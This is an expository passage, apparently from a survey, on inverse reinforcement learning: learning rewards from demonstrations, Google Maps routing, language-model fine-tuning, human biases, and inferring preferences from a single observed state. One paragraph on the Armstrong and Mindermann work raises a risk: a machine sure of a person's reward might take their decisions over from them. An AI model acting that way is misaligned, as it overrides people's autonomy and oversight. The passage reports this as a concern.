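| | Placing a plate in a rack | Pouring almonds into a cup |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method with a fixed sampling distribution | 0% | 10% |
| Guided cost learning, using the controller trained alongside the reward | 100% | 84.7% |
| Guided cost learning, using a new controller trained on the finished reward | 100% | 34% |

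When the researchers replaced the neural network with a simpler function of the robot's measurements, the robot never managed to pour. The last row matters most for inferring rewards, because a new controller trained on the learned reward should have succeeded about as often as the old one if that reward had captured what makes a good pour. Finn and colleagues explain that on hard tasks the learned reward is valid only near the demonstrations. One can keep the controller and discard the reward, as they note, but that gives up the main advantage of inferring a reward over copying behaviour.

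### A classifier that contains a reward

Another approach came from adversarial training, a technique for generating realistic images. One network produces examples, and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon applied this technique to behaviour in a method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL copies behaviour well but leaves no usable reward, because once the machine behaves like the person, the discriminator can do no better than assign a 50% probability that any example came from the person.

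Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a reward into the discriminator:

D(s,a) = exp(f(s,a)) / ( exp(f(s,a)) + π(a|s) )

D is the estimated probability that an action came from the person rather than the machine, π is the machine's policy, and f is a learned function. For example, if the machine takes an action 20% of the time and exp(f) is 0.6, then D is 0.75. The machine trains on the reward ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − ln π(a|s). In the example, this is ln 3, or about 1.10. The average of −ln π is the policy's entropy, so the machine maximises f plus causal entropy, as in the 2010 method. Fu and colleagues show that when the machine's policy is optimal for f, training the discriminator follows the gradient of the likelihood.

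This version still has a flaw. At the end of training D is one half everywhere, so exp(f) equals the person's own action probabilities. The "reward" is then just a record of what the person did, and a machine that maximised it somewhere else would repeat the old actions. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function h absorbs the value of being in each state, which leaves g as the reward. The function g provably equals the true reward plus a constant if the result of each action is certain, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are sufficiently connected.

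In their best-known test, a simulated four-legged "ant" demonstrated running. The researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The ant learned to turn to face the direction of travel and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130.3, less than half the 315.5 scored by a policy trained on the true reward. The inferred reward still transferred better than the policy that GAIL had copied from the healthy ant, which scored −58.8.

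Making the reward depend only on the state could also lower the score in an unchanged environment. A simulated runner called the half-cheetah scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with a reward that could depend on actions. The demonstrators in all these tests were programs trained on the true reward, so the tests did not measure how well the method works when human demonstrators make mistakes.

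### Updating the reward and the policy in turn

Adversarial training is often unstable. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) returned to maximizing the likelihood, but removed the inner loop that solved for the best policy after every change to the reward. Each round instead improves the policy once and then adjusts the reward once. The reward update estimates the usual gradient, demonstrated minus predicted, from one demonstrated trajectory and one generated by the current policy.

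The policy is never quite optimal for the current reward, so the predicted part of the gradient is always slightly wrong. Zeng and colleagues prove that the method still works if the reward changes slowly enough for the policy to keep up. After K rounds, the average squared slope of the likelihood is proportional to 1/√K, so making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. The proof assumes a smooth reward network and an environment where every policy settles into a stable long-run pattern of visits.

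For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the slope approaches zero, which could also happen at a local peak well below the best fit. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the method reaches the global maximum, but this result is for the likelihood averaged over unlimited demonstrations. When demonstrations are limited and outcomes are random, the update leaves out the correction for luck described in the previous section, so it maximises the min-max objective instead of the likelihood.

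Zeng and colleagues gave each algorithm one demonstrated trajectory. On an ant with healthy legs, their algorithm scored 4,984, the demonstrator 5,926, GAIL 1,154 and direct copying 760. They then repeated the disabled-ant test.

| Source of the reward | Score of the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 130.3 |
| f-IRL | 156.5 |
| Single-loop maximum likelihood | 187.7 |
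| True reward | 320.2 |

The adversarial score is identical to the one Fu and colleagues published, so it probably did not come from a new run. f-IRL, from 2020, matches how often the demonstrator visits each state. IQ-Learn, from 2021, learns soft Q-values directly, then derives the reward from them. Zeng and colleagues attribute IQ-Learn's failure to Q-values that depend heavily on the original dynamics and only roughly satisfy the soft Bellman equation.

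### Learning from records alone

These methods let the machine practise in the environment, which would be unacceptable when treating patients. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) developed a version that uses only existing records. It trains several neural networks to predict the results of actions, then infers the reward using these predictions in place of the environment. It subtracts a penalty from the reward where the predictions are uncertain.

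They prove that the resulting error in the likelihood is at most proportional to the average error in the transition probabilities, counting only the situations that the demonstrator visits. The records therefore don't have to cover the rest of the environment. But the bound includes a factor of γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, so small errors in the model can cause a large error in the likelihood when the demonstrator plans far ahead.

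The penalty can also make the inferred reward less informative, because it measures the observer's ignorance but the human model treats it as something the person is trying to avoid. For example, if doctors never prescribe a certain drug, the records contain little about its effects. The penalty alone might then explain why the doctors avoid the drug, and we could learn little from the inferred reward about whether they considered it harmful.

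The researchers tested their method on three simulated robots, using three datasets for each. It scored highest in every case except the three with the hopper, a one-legged robot. With the dataset that best covered the demonstrator's behaviour, the method scored 11,231 on the half-cheetah, compared with 12,175 for the demonstrator and 4,472 for direct copying.

### Choice models without transition probabilities

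It is also possible to skip the model of the world and learn Q-values directly from recorded transitions. In 2019 Jain, Doshi and Banerjee, in *Model-Free IRL Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, adapted Vroman's likelihood method in this way. After each recorded move from s to s′, their algorithm updates

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α ( r(s,a) + γ V(s′) )

where α is a small step size. They tried two definitions of V(s′): Vroman's weighted average and a plain average over all actions. For the commuter's two routes, worth −10 and −12, the plain average is −11, compared with −10.24 for Vroman's. The plain average implies that the person will choose later actions at random, which is hard to defend as a description of people. But the calculation always converges, which the weighted version does not guarantee, and it performed significantly better in tests that included recordings of cars merging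 onto a congested freeway.

Economists had a similar reason to avoid transition probabilities. Hotz and Miller's method needs the expected future total of each feature, and estimating it normally requires a model of how states change. In work first circulated in 2019, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt instead estimated these totals by temporal-difference learning, which fits the total from one state to the feature's current amount plus γ times the total from the next recorded state. One of their methods represents the totals as weighted sums of simple functions, and the other fits them by repeated regression, which can use neural networks. In *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2025) point out that the repeated regressions can diverge even with unlimited data, and that the weighted-sum method solves only an approximate version of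 the Bellman equation.

Kang and colleagues instead train a network to estimate Q-values that both make the recorded choices probable and satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The choices alone determine only the differences between the actions' Q-values in each state, which are enough to imitate the person. Recovering a reward also requires the Bellman equation and an assumption that fixes the reward of one action in each state.

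A simple way to impose the equation would be to penalise the squared difference between Q(s,a) and r(s,a) + γV(s′) for each recorded transition. However, this also penalises randomness. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state worth 4 or −4 with equal probability, and γ is 1. The correct Q-value is 0, but the squared difference is 16 every time. In general,

average squared difference = (true error)² + γ² × variance of V(s′)

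Kang and colleagues train a second network to predict the average value of the next state, which lets them remove the variance term. They prove that, under their assumptions, the combined training reaches the global optimum even if the reward is not a weighted sum of features. The key step is to show that the slope of the objective can be zero only at its minimum.

The guaranteed rate of convergence is slow. The error falls with the fourth root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. Halving the error due to limited data takes four times as many observations. In simulated versions of Rust's bus problem, including one with a very large number of states, the method matched or outperformed its competitors. The paper reports no comparable test on human decisions.

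### Google Maps

Road networks avoid most of these difficulties because the map supplies the dynamics. Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, could therefore keep the exact calculation and focus on making it faster. Their road network had about 200 million states, and they trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million.

A reward is more practical here than a copied policy because one set of road rewards works for every destination. A policy needs separate probabilities for each destination, since drivers going to different places take different turns at the same junction. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and use an ordinary route-finding algorithm when someone asks for directions.

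Receding horizon inverse planning combines two human models from earlier sections. It assumes that the driver considers all possible paths for the first H steps, as in maximum entropy, and follows the best path after that. Setting H to 1 gives Ramachandran and Amir's rule, and an infinite H gives maximum entropy. H = 10 was the most accurate setting and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. To save more time, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions with separate rewards and merged road segments where the driver has no choice.

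Barnes and colleagues also had to handle paths that loop. If every corner offers three streets and each street costs c, each extra step triples the number of paths and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−c). The total weight of all paths is therefore finite only if c is greater than ln 3, about 1.10. They prove a general version of this condition, which explains why maximum entropy training sometimes broke down when the road costs became too small.

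Accuracy is how often the highest-reward route exactly matched the driver's route. The table gives results for nine cities. "Two-wheelers" are vehicles such as mopeds and scooters.

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Inferred reward, weighted features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
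| Inferred reward, one parameter per road connection | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Inferred reward, neural network plus one parameter per connection | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, exact matches for cars rose from 42.8% with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6%, a relative improvement of about 16%. The often-quoted range of 16 to 24% combines this with the two-wheeler result, which comes only from the nine cities. The average overlap between the predicted and actual routes rose less, from 69% to 72%.

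Almost all of the model's 360 million parameters are adjustments to single road connections, and the neural network has only 144,000. These adjustments account for more than half of the improvement for cars in the table, but many of them seem to correct errors in the map instead of describing preferences. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the method gave it a large positive adjustment, which improves directions but doesn't mean that drivers enjoy the road.

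The choice of human model mattered much less. With the same reward network, the optimal-Q rule matched 49.9% of car trips, maximum entropy 50.1% and the new method 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues call the last difference statistically significant, but its p-value was 0.051, and the corresponding p-value for two-wheelers was 0.122.

The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so their routes partly reflect its earlier recommendations. The study is also limited because it compared predicted routes with past trips. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) stress that a reward can reproduce current routes without predicting how drivers would respond to a toll or a road closure. They find limited evidence so far from actual interventions or from applying a reward to a different network.

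### Written answers as demonstrations

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and adding the token is a deterministic transition. An answer written by a person is therefore a demonstration.

Ordinary fine-tuning on such answers adjusts the model to maximise Σ_t ln π(a_t|s_t), the log-probability of the tokens that people wrote. This maximum likelihood method estimates a policy rather than a reward, so the model learns to copy people's answers, and the method doesn't produce a separate score for answers.

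We can always construct a reward that explains the fitted policy by giving each token the reward ln π(a|s), with γ = 1. After the last token, no reward remains, so V is 0. One step earlier, each soft Q-value is ln π(a|s), so V is ln Σ_a π(a|s) = ln 1 = 0. The same calculation applies at every earlier token, so the softmax over these Q-values is exactly π. The simple version of the adversarial method produces this same reward, which contains no information beyond the policy. An inferred reward can therefore lead to different behaviour only if something restricts it, such as a smaller network or a penalty, or if the training procedure itself affects the result.

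One such difference is that fine-tuning only trains the model to continue text that people wrote, whereas in use it has to continue its own text, including its mistakes. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024), Jiaxiang Li, Siliang Zeng and colleagues trained a reward to score people's answers above the model's own, and trained the model on that reward in turn. For models with about one billion and seven billion parameters, this gave better benchmark results than ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Some of those results were scores from a separate reward model, which are only indirect evidence of what the writers valued.

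*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues, also from 2024, adapted IQ-Learn to language. It showed that the method amounts to ordinary fine-tuning plus a term that links the values of successive tokens. The resulting models performed well on the tasks and kept more variety in their answers, even when they generated no new text during training.

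Most rewards for language models still come from people's choices between pairs of answers, which use the same softmax with two options.

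## Human biases and the attempt to learn them together with the reward, from 2016

The human models described so far treat departures from the best choice as random. People also repeat the same mistakes, which random noise describes badly. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month ahead, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. Suppose this happens with eight papers out of ten. An observer who applies the Boltzmann rule to the choice between finishing late and finishing on time will infer that the reward for finishing late is higher by 1.39, the same figure as for the commuter's eight evenings in the park. Watching more papers will make the observer more confident in this conclusion, even though the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged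 the work.

False beliefs and forgetting cause similar problems. Someone who walks to a restaurant that has closed seems to like the walk, and someone who can't remember where they left their phone seems to enjoy searching the kitchen. Even a person who makes no mistakes can mislead an observer by acting to teach, because that may not be the best way to do the task. Researchers have tried to build such behaviour into the human model. They have also tried to learn the human model from data along with the reward, but this requires assumptions that behaviour cannot confirm.

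### A diner who gives in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, added false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting to the Boltzmann rule. A hyperbolic discounter multiplies a reward that is d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With the usual discount factor γ, each extra step of waiting reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so someone who prefers the later of two rewards keeps preferring it. A hyperbolic discounter may switch to the earlier one as it approaches.

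In the paper's main example, a diner sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Someone who wanted donuts would have gone to a branch closer to the start, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. To see how discounting explains the walk, suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 12 and the café is worth 23.

| | Nearer donut branch | Donut branch on the short route | Café by the short route | Café by a detour |
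|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps from the start | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Discounted value at the start | 2.00 | 1.71 | 2.56 | 2.09 |
| Discounted value after five steps on the short route | – | 6.00 | 5.75 | – |

A naive diner, who doesn't foresee the change of heart, heads for the café but gives in when one step away from the donuts. A sophisticated diner knows the short route would end in donuts and takes the detour, which is worth slightly more than the nearer branch.

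An observer can use the diner's walk to infer what they value. If k is 1 and there is little noise, the naive diner's walk implies that the café is worth between 1.5 and 2 times as much to them as the donuts, so they prefer the place where they didn't eat. If the ratio were lower, the diner would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if it were higher, they would have resisted the temptation. If k is 0.2, the range shrinks to between 1.30 and 1.33, and if k is 0.1, no values would produce this walk.

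Evans and colleagues therefore computed a joint posterior over the rewards, the diner's beliefs, the discount rate k, the amount of noise, and whether the diner was naive, sophisticated or not a discounter at all. Temptation explains the walk only for a narrow range of rewards, so the posterior also gives weight to explanations that fit a wider range, such as that the diner didn't know the nearer branch was open.

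The diner was fictional, so there was no true answer to check against, and the researchers compared the model with human judges instead. In one test, 120 participants knew that the diner had accurate information and saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. Participants without this background wrote their own explanations and favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. The model ranked the same three explanations highest. In a third test, the diner ate donuts on two trips out of three. The model gave a 59% probability that the diner preferred the café, and 54% of 50 participants agreed, with a margin of error of seven points, so the participants may have been evenly split. The result from a model without time inconsistency, however, was that the diner preferred donuts.

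Agreement with human judges is a weak standard if the judges all overlook the same things, and Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority. Knowing that the person discounts hyperbolically may also not be enough to infer the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that such a person's behaviour generally reveals too little about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy.

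People can also hold false beliefs about how the world works. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that an agent acts optimally according to its own model of the task, which may be wrong. They find the model and the reward that together make the recorded actions most probable. In tests on simulated players who steer towards a firefly that flashes briefly and disappears, the method recovered the players' assumptions about as accurately as the limited data allowed. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider a person who gives a robot feedback while misunderstanding what the robot's actions do.

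### Showing a task instead of doing it

A cook who is teaching a beginner may wash their hands with exaggerated care after touching raw chicken. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher as choosing a demonstration ζ with probability

P(ζ|R) ∝ P_obs(R|ζ)^α

where P_obs is the posterior of an observer who thinks the person is simply doing the task, with Boltzmann noise, and α sets how hard the teacher tries. Suppose someone heading for goal X takes either of two routes equally often, while someone heading for goal Y strays onto the northern route 5% of the time and the southern route 25% of the time. Seeing the northern route gives the observer a 91% probability that the goal is X, compared with 67% for the southern one. A teacher with α = 4 who is choosing between these routes takes the northern one 78% of the time, even though both are equally good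 ways to reach X.

People do something similar. In the first experiment, 59 participants moved to a known goal on a grid with three possible goals. Those who had to show a partner where the reward was took the less ambiguous route on an average of 1.82 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to get there. In the second experiment, 58 participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, where each of three colours was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Participants who were teaching wandered across the safe colours and revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

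Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of paths to the maximum-likelihood algorithm from 2011, which assumes that nobody is teaching. It came closer to the true reward with the teachers' paths. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to collect deliberate demonstrations, but the researchers had constrained the algorithm so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have inferred a positive reward for a safe tile because teachers looped on it.

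### Opposite rewards that fit equally well

All these models require a researcher to decide in advance which departures from rationality to allow, and nobody has a complete list. An alternative is to learn the planning rule, which turns a person's reward into behaviour, together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate the two.

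They start with an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a planning rule and a reward. For the commuter who takes the park on 80% of evenings, each of these pairs fits the behaviour perfectly.

| Planning rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the better route (β = 1) | Park ahead by 1.39 |
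| Usually picks the worse route (β = −1) | Road ahead by 1.39 |
| Takes the park on 80% of evenings whatever the reward | Anything at all |

The last row shows that every reward is compatible with some planning rule. The middle row is an example of a general method. If a reward and a planning rule together fit the behaviour, we can reverse the sign of the reward and change the planning rule so that the person pursues the opposite of their reward. The two reversals cancel, so the new pair predicts the same behaviour in every situation, including those nobody has observed yet.

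This is worse than the ambiguity about β and the size of the reward, which did not affect the ranking of the routes. A navigation app that relied on the middle row would send the commuter into traffic. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that whatever policy a machine follows, some reward compatible with the evidence makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

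Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that this doesn't help. The argument goes as follows:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the behaviour, by applying the planning rule to the reward. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for any pair.
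2. The habit pair in the last row, with a reward of zero, needs only the program for the behaviour and a few extra instructions.
3. So the habit pair is about as simple as a pair can be. The same is true of a pair in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the person simply takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
4. Reversing both signs adds only a few instructions, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally simple.

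A preference for simplicity would then favour the empty explanations if the true pair is more complicated than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, and give informal reasons. A sensible account of a person's biases has to include how strong each one is and when it applies. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so a particular account of someone's biases contains information that isn't in the behaviour. The fourth step doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the true pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

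Program length depends on the programming language, but designing a language that gives the true pair a one-character name would require already knowing the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the true pair either, because the habit pair runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planning rule and the reward to be about equally complicated would exclude the pairs in steps 2 and 3, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that other empty explanations could split their complexity between the two parts.

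*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up essay, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either theory, but the choice matters with preferences because a machine that acts on a person's reward will do opposite things depending on which pair it adopts.

### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and their judgements often agree. The proof applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. These "normative assumptions", as they call them, include beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

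The Boltzmann rule with a positive β is already an assumption of this kind, because it excludes the reversed pair. The proof is therefore compatible with inverse reinforcement learning, but it shows that every estimate depends partly on the observer's assumptions, and that collecting more behaviour won't correct those assumptions if they are wrong.

Asking the person doesn't avoid the problem by itself. An answer is another action, and to interpret it the observer has to assume that the person is honest and understands their own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

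Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could help more. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that he holds the winning pair. These rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is high or low. We would still have to know what each variable stands for, which is much harder to work out for the parts of a human brain.

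Settling on a sensible pair of reward and planner would create another problem. If a machine is confident of a person's reward and believes that the person pursues it badly, it can collect more of that reward by making the decisions itself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not represent a person's interest in making their own choices.

### Learning the bias from many tasks

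Shah and colleagues tested whether a few modest assumptions would be enough in practice. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments, so that many tasks provide evidence about a single planning rule. This excludes rules that change arbitrarily from task to task, but it doesn't exclude a person who consistently pursues the opposite of their reward. They therefore tried two further assumptions. In one version the observer knows the person's reward in some tasks, and in the other the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the person is close to optimal.

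They represented the planning rule by a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation. Its inputs are a map and a reward, and its output is the probability of each action. When some rewards are known, the method has two stages:

1. Adjust the network until it reproduces the person's behaviour in the tasks with known rewards.
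2. Fix the network, and in each remaining task adjust the reward until the network predicts what the person did.

When no rewards are known, the network starts out close to rational planning, and the method then adjusts the network and the rewards to fit the behaviour.

The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around small grids with good and bad squares, where each move could slip sideways. Some were hyperbolic discounters, either naive or sophisticated. Overconfident ones underestimated the chance of slipping and walked close to dangerous squares, while underconfident ones took long detours around them. Short-sighted ones settled for a small reward nearby because they did not look far enough ahead to see a larger one.

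Learning the planning rule could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximates planning, and its approximation errors were far larger than the gain from learning the bias. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better, even in the easier version where some rewards were known. Assuming near-optimality made the method more robust to different kinds of demonstrator, but the network's errors outweighed that benefit too.

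Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need a compromise between learning from data and using what psychologists already know about biases. The size of the loss is probably due more to the planning networks of 2019 than to biases. Better networks should reduce it, but they wouldn't remove the need to know some rewards or to assume that people are nearly optimal. From 2021, researchers studied as a separate question how far a wrong model of the person can distort the inferred reward.

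### Near-duplicates and habits

Other researchers have kept the general idea of noisy choice and repaired particular faults in the Boltzmann rule. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, return to Debreu's objection that near copies of an option draw too many choices. The problem is severe for robots, because a robot arm can follow endless slightly different paths. Their rule divides each trajectory's weight by how crowded its surroundings are:

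P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / Σ_ζ′ s(ζ,ζ′)

The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls towards zero as their features diverge. If the city splits the commuter's park path into two identical lanes, the weight of 4 is divided by 2, giving each lane a weight of 2. The park's total stays at 4, against 1 for the road, so the commuter still takes the park on 80% of evenings.

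Bobu and colleagues tested the new rule on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. Participants chose a path around an obstacle. When there was one path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same left-hand path and three similar paths on the right, and 41% of them went left. The Boltzmann rule predicts that this share would fall to 23%, while the new rule predicts no change. The data clearly contradict the Boltzmann prediction and are consistent with the new one, although only 37 people saw the version with four paths.

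The researchers also asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for example to keep it away from a laptop. Computing the likelihood requires a sample of alternative paths, and the inferred reward can depend on which paths are in the sample. In the laptop task, with a single demonstration and up to 100 alternatives, the new rule gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann rule. The difference disappeared with 300 or more alternatives. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann rule was more consistent. Nobody knew the participants' true rewards, so the test could measure only the consistency of the answers, not their accuracy. The new rule also depends on the observer's choice of features, because these determine which paths count as similar.

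In 2022 Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan addressed a different fault, that the Boltzmann rule treats each error as independent of the last. Their Boltzmann policy distribution gives a probability to each whole policy, with better policies more probable, so an observer can learn a person's habits. Suppose the commuter has turned left on nine evenings in a row at a corner where both streets are equally good. The Boltzmann rule still gives a left turn on the tenth evening a probability of 50%. If the observer instead starts by treating every long-run frequency of left turns as equally likely, the probability rises to 10/11, or 91%. An observer inferring rewards can then attribute the nine left turns to habit, without concluding that the commuter values one street more than the other.

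### People who forget and people who are still learning

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, attribute some apparently irrational behaviour to forgetting. Their simulated person looks at an object in one room, then walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object at the far end. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed chance of vanishing, and the person acts sensibly on whatever memories remain. If that chance is 40%, the memory of a single glimpse has only about an 8% chance of lasting five steps, so the person stays longer to look. At 70%, the person sometimes walks back to check. An observer who assumed the person had a perfect memory might conclude that the person liked the room.

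The method estimates a person's rate of forgetting and current beliefs from their movements. On average, its error about the rate fell by 90% within 45 steps. Zhu and colleagues then trained a simulated assistant that mostly left people with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and told the most forgetful which way to turn. But in these tests the method was given what the person wanted and an exact model of their memory, except for the rate of forgetting. Inferring the reward as well would be harder, and the researchers did not test the method on people.

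The models described so far also assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's preferences while that person is still learning them. They prove theorems and report no experiments.

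In their more favourable case, the viewer follows the Boltzmann rule with reward estimates that approach the true values over time. The observer can compute the reward from the overall choice frequencies, as for the commuter, without knowing when the learning stopped. For example, suppose the viewer picks thrillers and comedies equally often for 20 nights and then picks thrillers 80% of the time. With β = 1, the true reward gap between thrillers and comedies is 1.39. After 100 nights, thrillers make up 74% of the record and the observer estimates a gap of 1.05. After 1,000 nights, the estimate is 1.35. If the viewer learns at a typical rate, the average error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of choices. The guarantee is weaker when the viewer rarely picks an option, because the observer then has little evidence about its value.

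The only assumption in the other case is that the viewer's average loss from poor choices eventually vanishes. An observer can then do nearly as well as the viewer by recommending whatever the viewer picked last, but can't recover the rest of the reward. A viewer who watches thrillers every night satisfies the assumption whether they dislike everything else or like all genres equally. The viewing record is the same either way, so the service can't learn from it what to offer when it runs out of thrillers.

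## Inferring a reward from a single observed state, from 2019

Every method described so far needs a record of what a person did, but the state of a person's surroundings can also show what they want. If the books in a house are in alphabetical order, somebody sorted them and presumably wanted them sorted. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into a form of maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning. Its algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), takes a single observed state of the environment, assumes that a person has been acting there for some time, and searches for the reward that makes that state most probable.

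The method is meant to infer preferences that instructions leave out. In the paper's main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest path runs through a vase. A reward that mentions only the door gives the robot no reason to walk around the vase, even if the robot can predict that the vase will break. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain that people forget to state such preferences because there are so many and the world already satisfies them. Other researchers had proposed penalising a robot for any change it causes, but this also discourages changes that people want. For example, a robot told to fetch coffee might buy some to avoid disturbing the water supply and the coffee maker at home.

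### An intact vase

Suppose Alice crossed a room once, by one of two equally short routes, and one of them would have knocked over a vase. Breaking the vase costs her w, which could be zero or even negative, and β is 1. A robot arrives later and finds the vase intact, so she must have taken the other route. The Boltzmann rule gives this outcome a probability of

P(intact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w))

This is 50% if she doesn't care about the vase and keeps rising with w, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite, as it was for the commuter who took the park path every evening. Shah and colleagues add a Gaussian prior, which favours weights near zero. With a standard normal prior, the best estimate maximises ln P(intact) − w²/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

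1 / (1 + exp(w)) = w

and the solution is about 0.40. If Alice crossed ten such rooms and left ten separate vases intact, the left side is ten times as large and the estimate rises to 1.63. If she never had a reason to pass a vase, the intact vase is equally probable under every w, and the estimate stays at zero.

The prior largely determines these numbers. Doubling its standard deviation would raise the estimate for a single vase from 0.40 to 1.04. A single vase is also weak evidence, since under the standard normal prior there is still about a one-in-three chance that w is negative, meaning that Alice would rather have the vase broken.

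The evidence becomes stronger if she passed the same vase many times, because a broken vase stays broken. Ten trips allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of routes, and only one of them leaves the vase intact. If breaking it costs w once, each of the other 1,023 sequences has a weight of exp(−w), so

P(intact) = 1 / (1 + 1,023 exp(−w))

Someone who didn't care would leave the vase intact about once in a thousand times. With the standard normal prior, the estimate is now 1.00. It is lower than for ten separate vases because the slope of the log-likelihood equals the number of predicted breakages that the robot doesn't find, which can't exceed one for a single vase.

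### Summing over every possible past

In most environments, many different pasts could have led to the same state. Let s₀ be the observed state, s_−T the state T steps earlier, and τ a complete past that connects them. The likelihood of the observed state is the sum of the probabilities of all the pasts that end in it:

p(s₀|θ) = Σ_τ p(s_−T) Π_t π_t(a_t|s_t) P(s_t+1|s_t,a_t)

The policy π is the softmax over soft Q-values from the maximum causal entropy method. To find the gradient, differentiate each term of the sum, using the fact that the slope of p(τ) equals p(τ) times the slope of its logarithm:

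∇ ln p(s₀|θ) = Σ_τ [ p(τ|θ) / p(s₀|θ) ] ∇ ln p(τ|θ)

The fraction in brackets is the probability of that past, given the observed state and the current weights. Next to it is the gradient for an ordinary demonstration. So RLSP treats every possible past as a demonstration and weights it by that probability.

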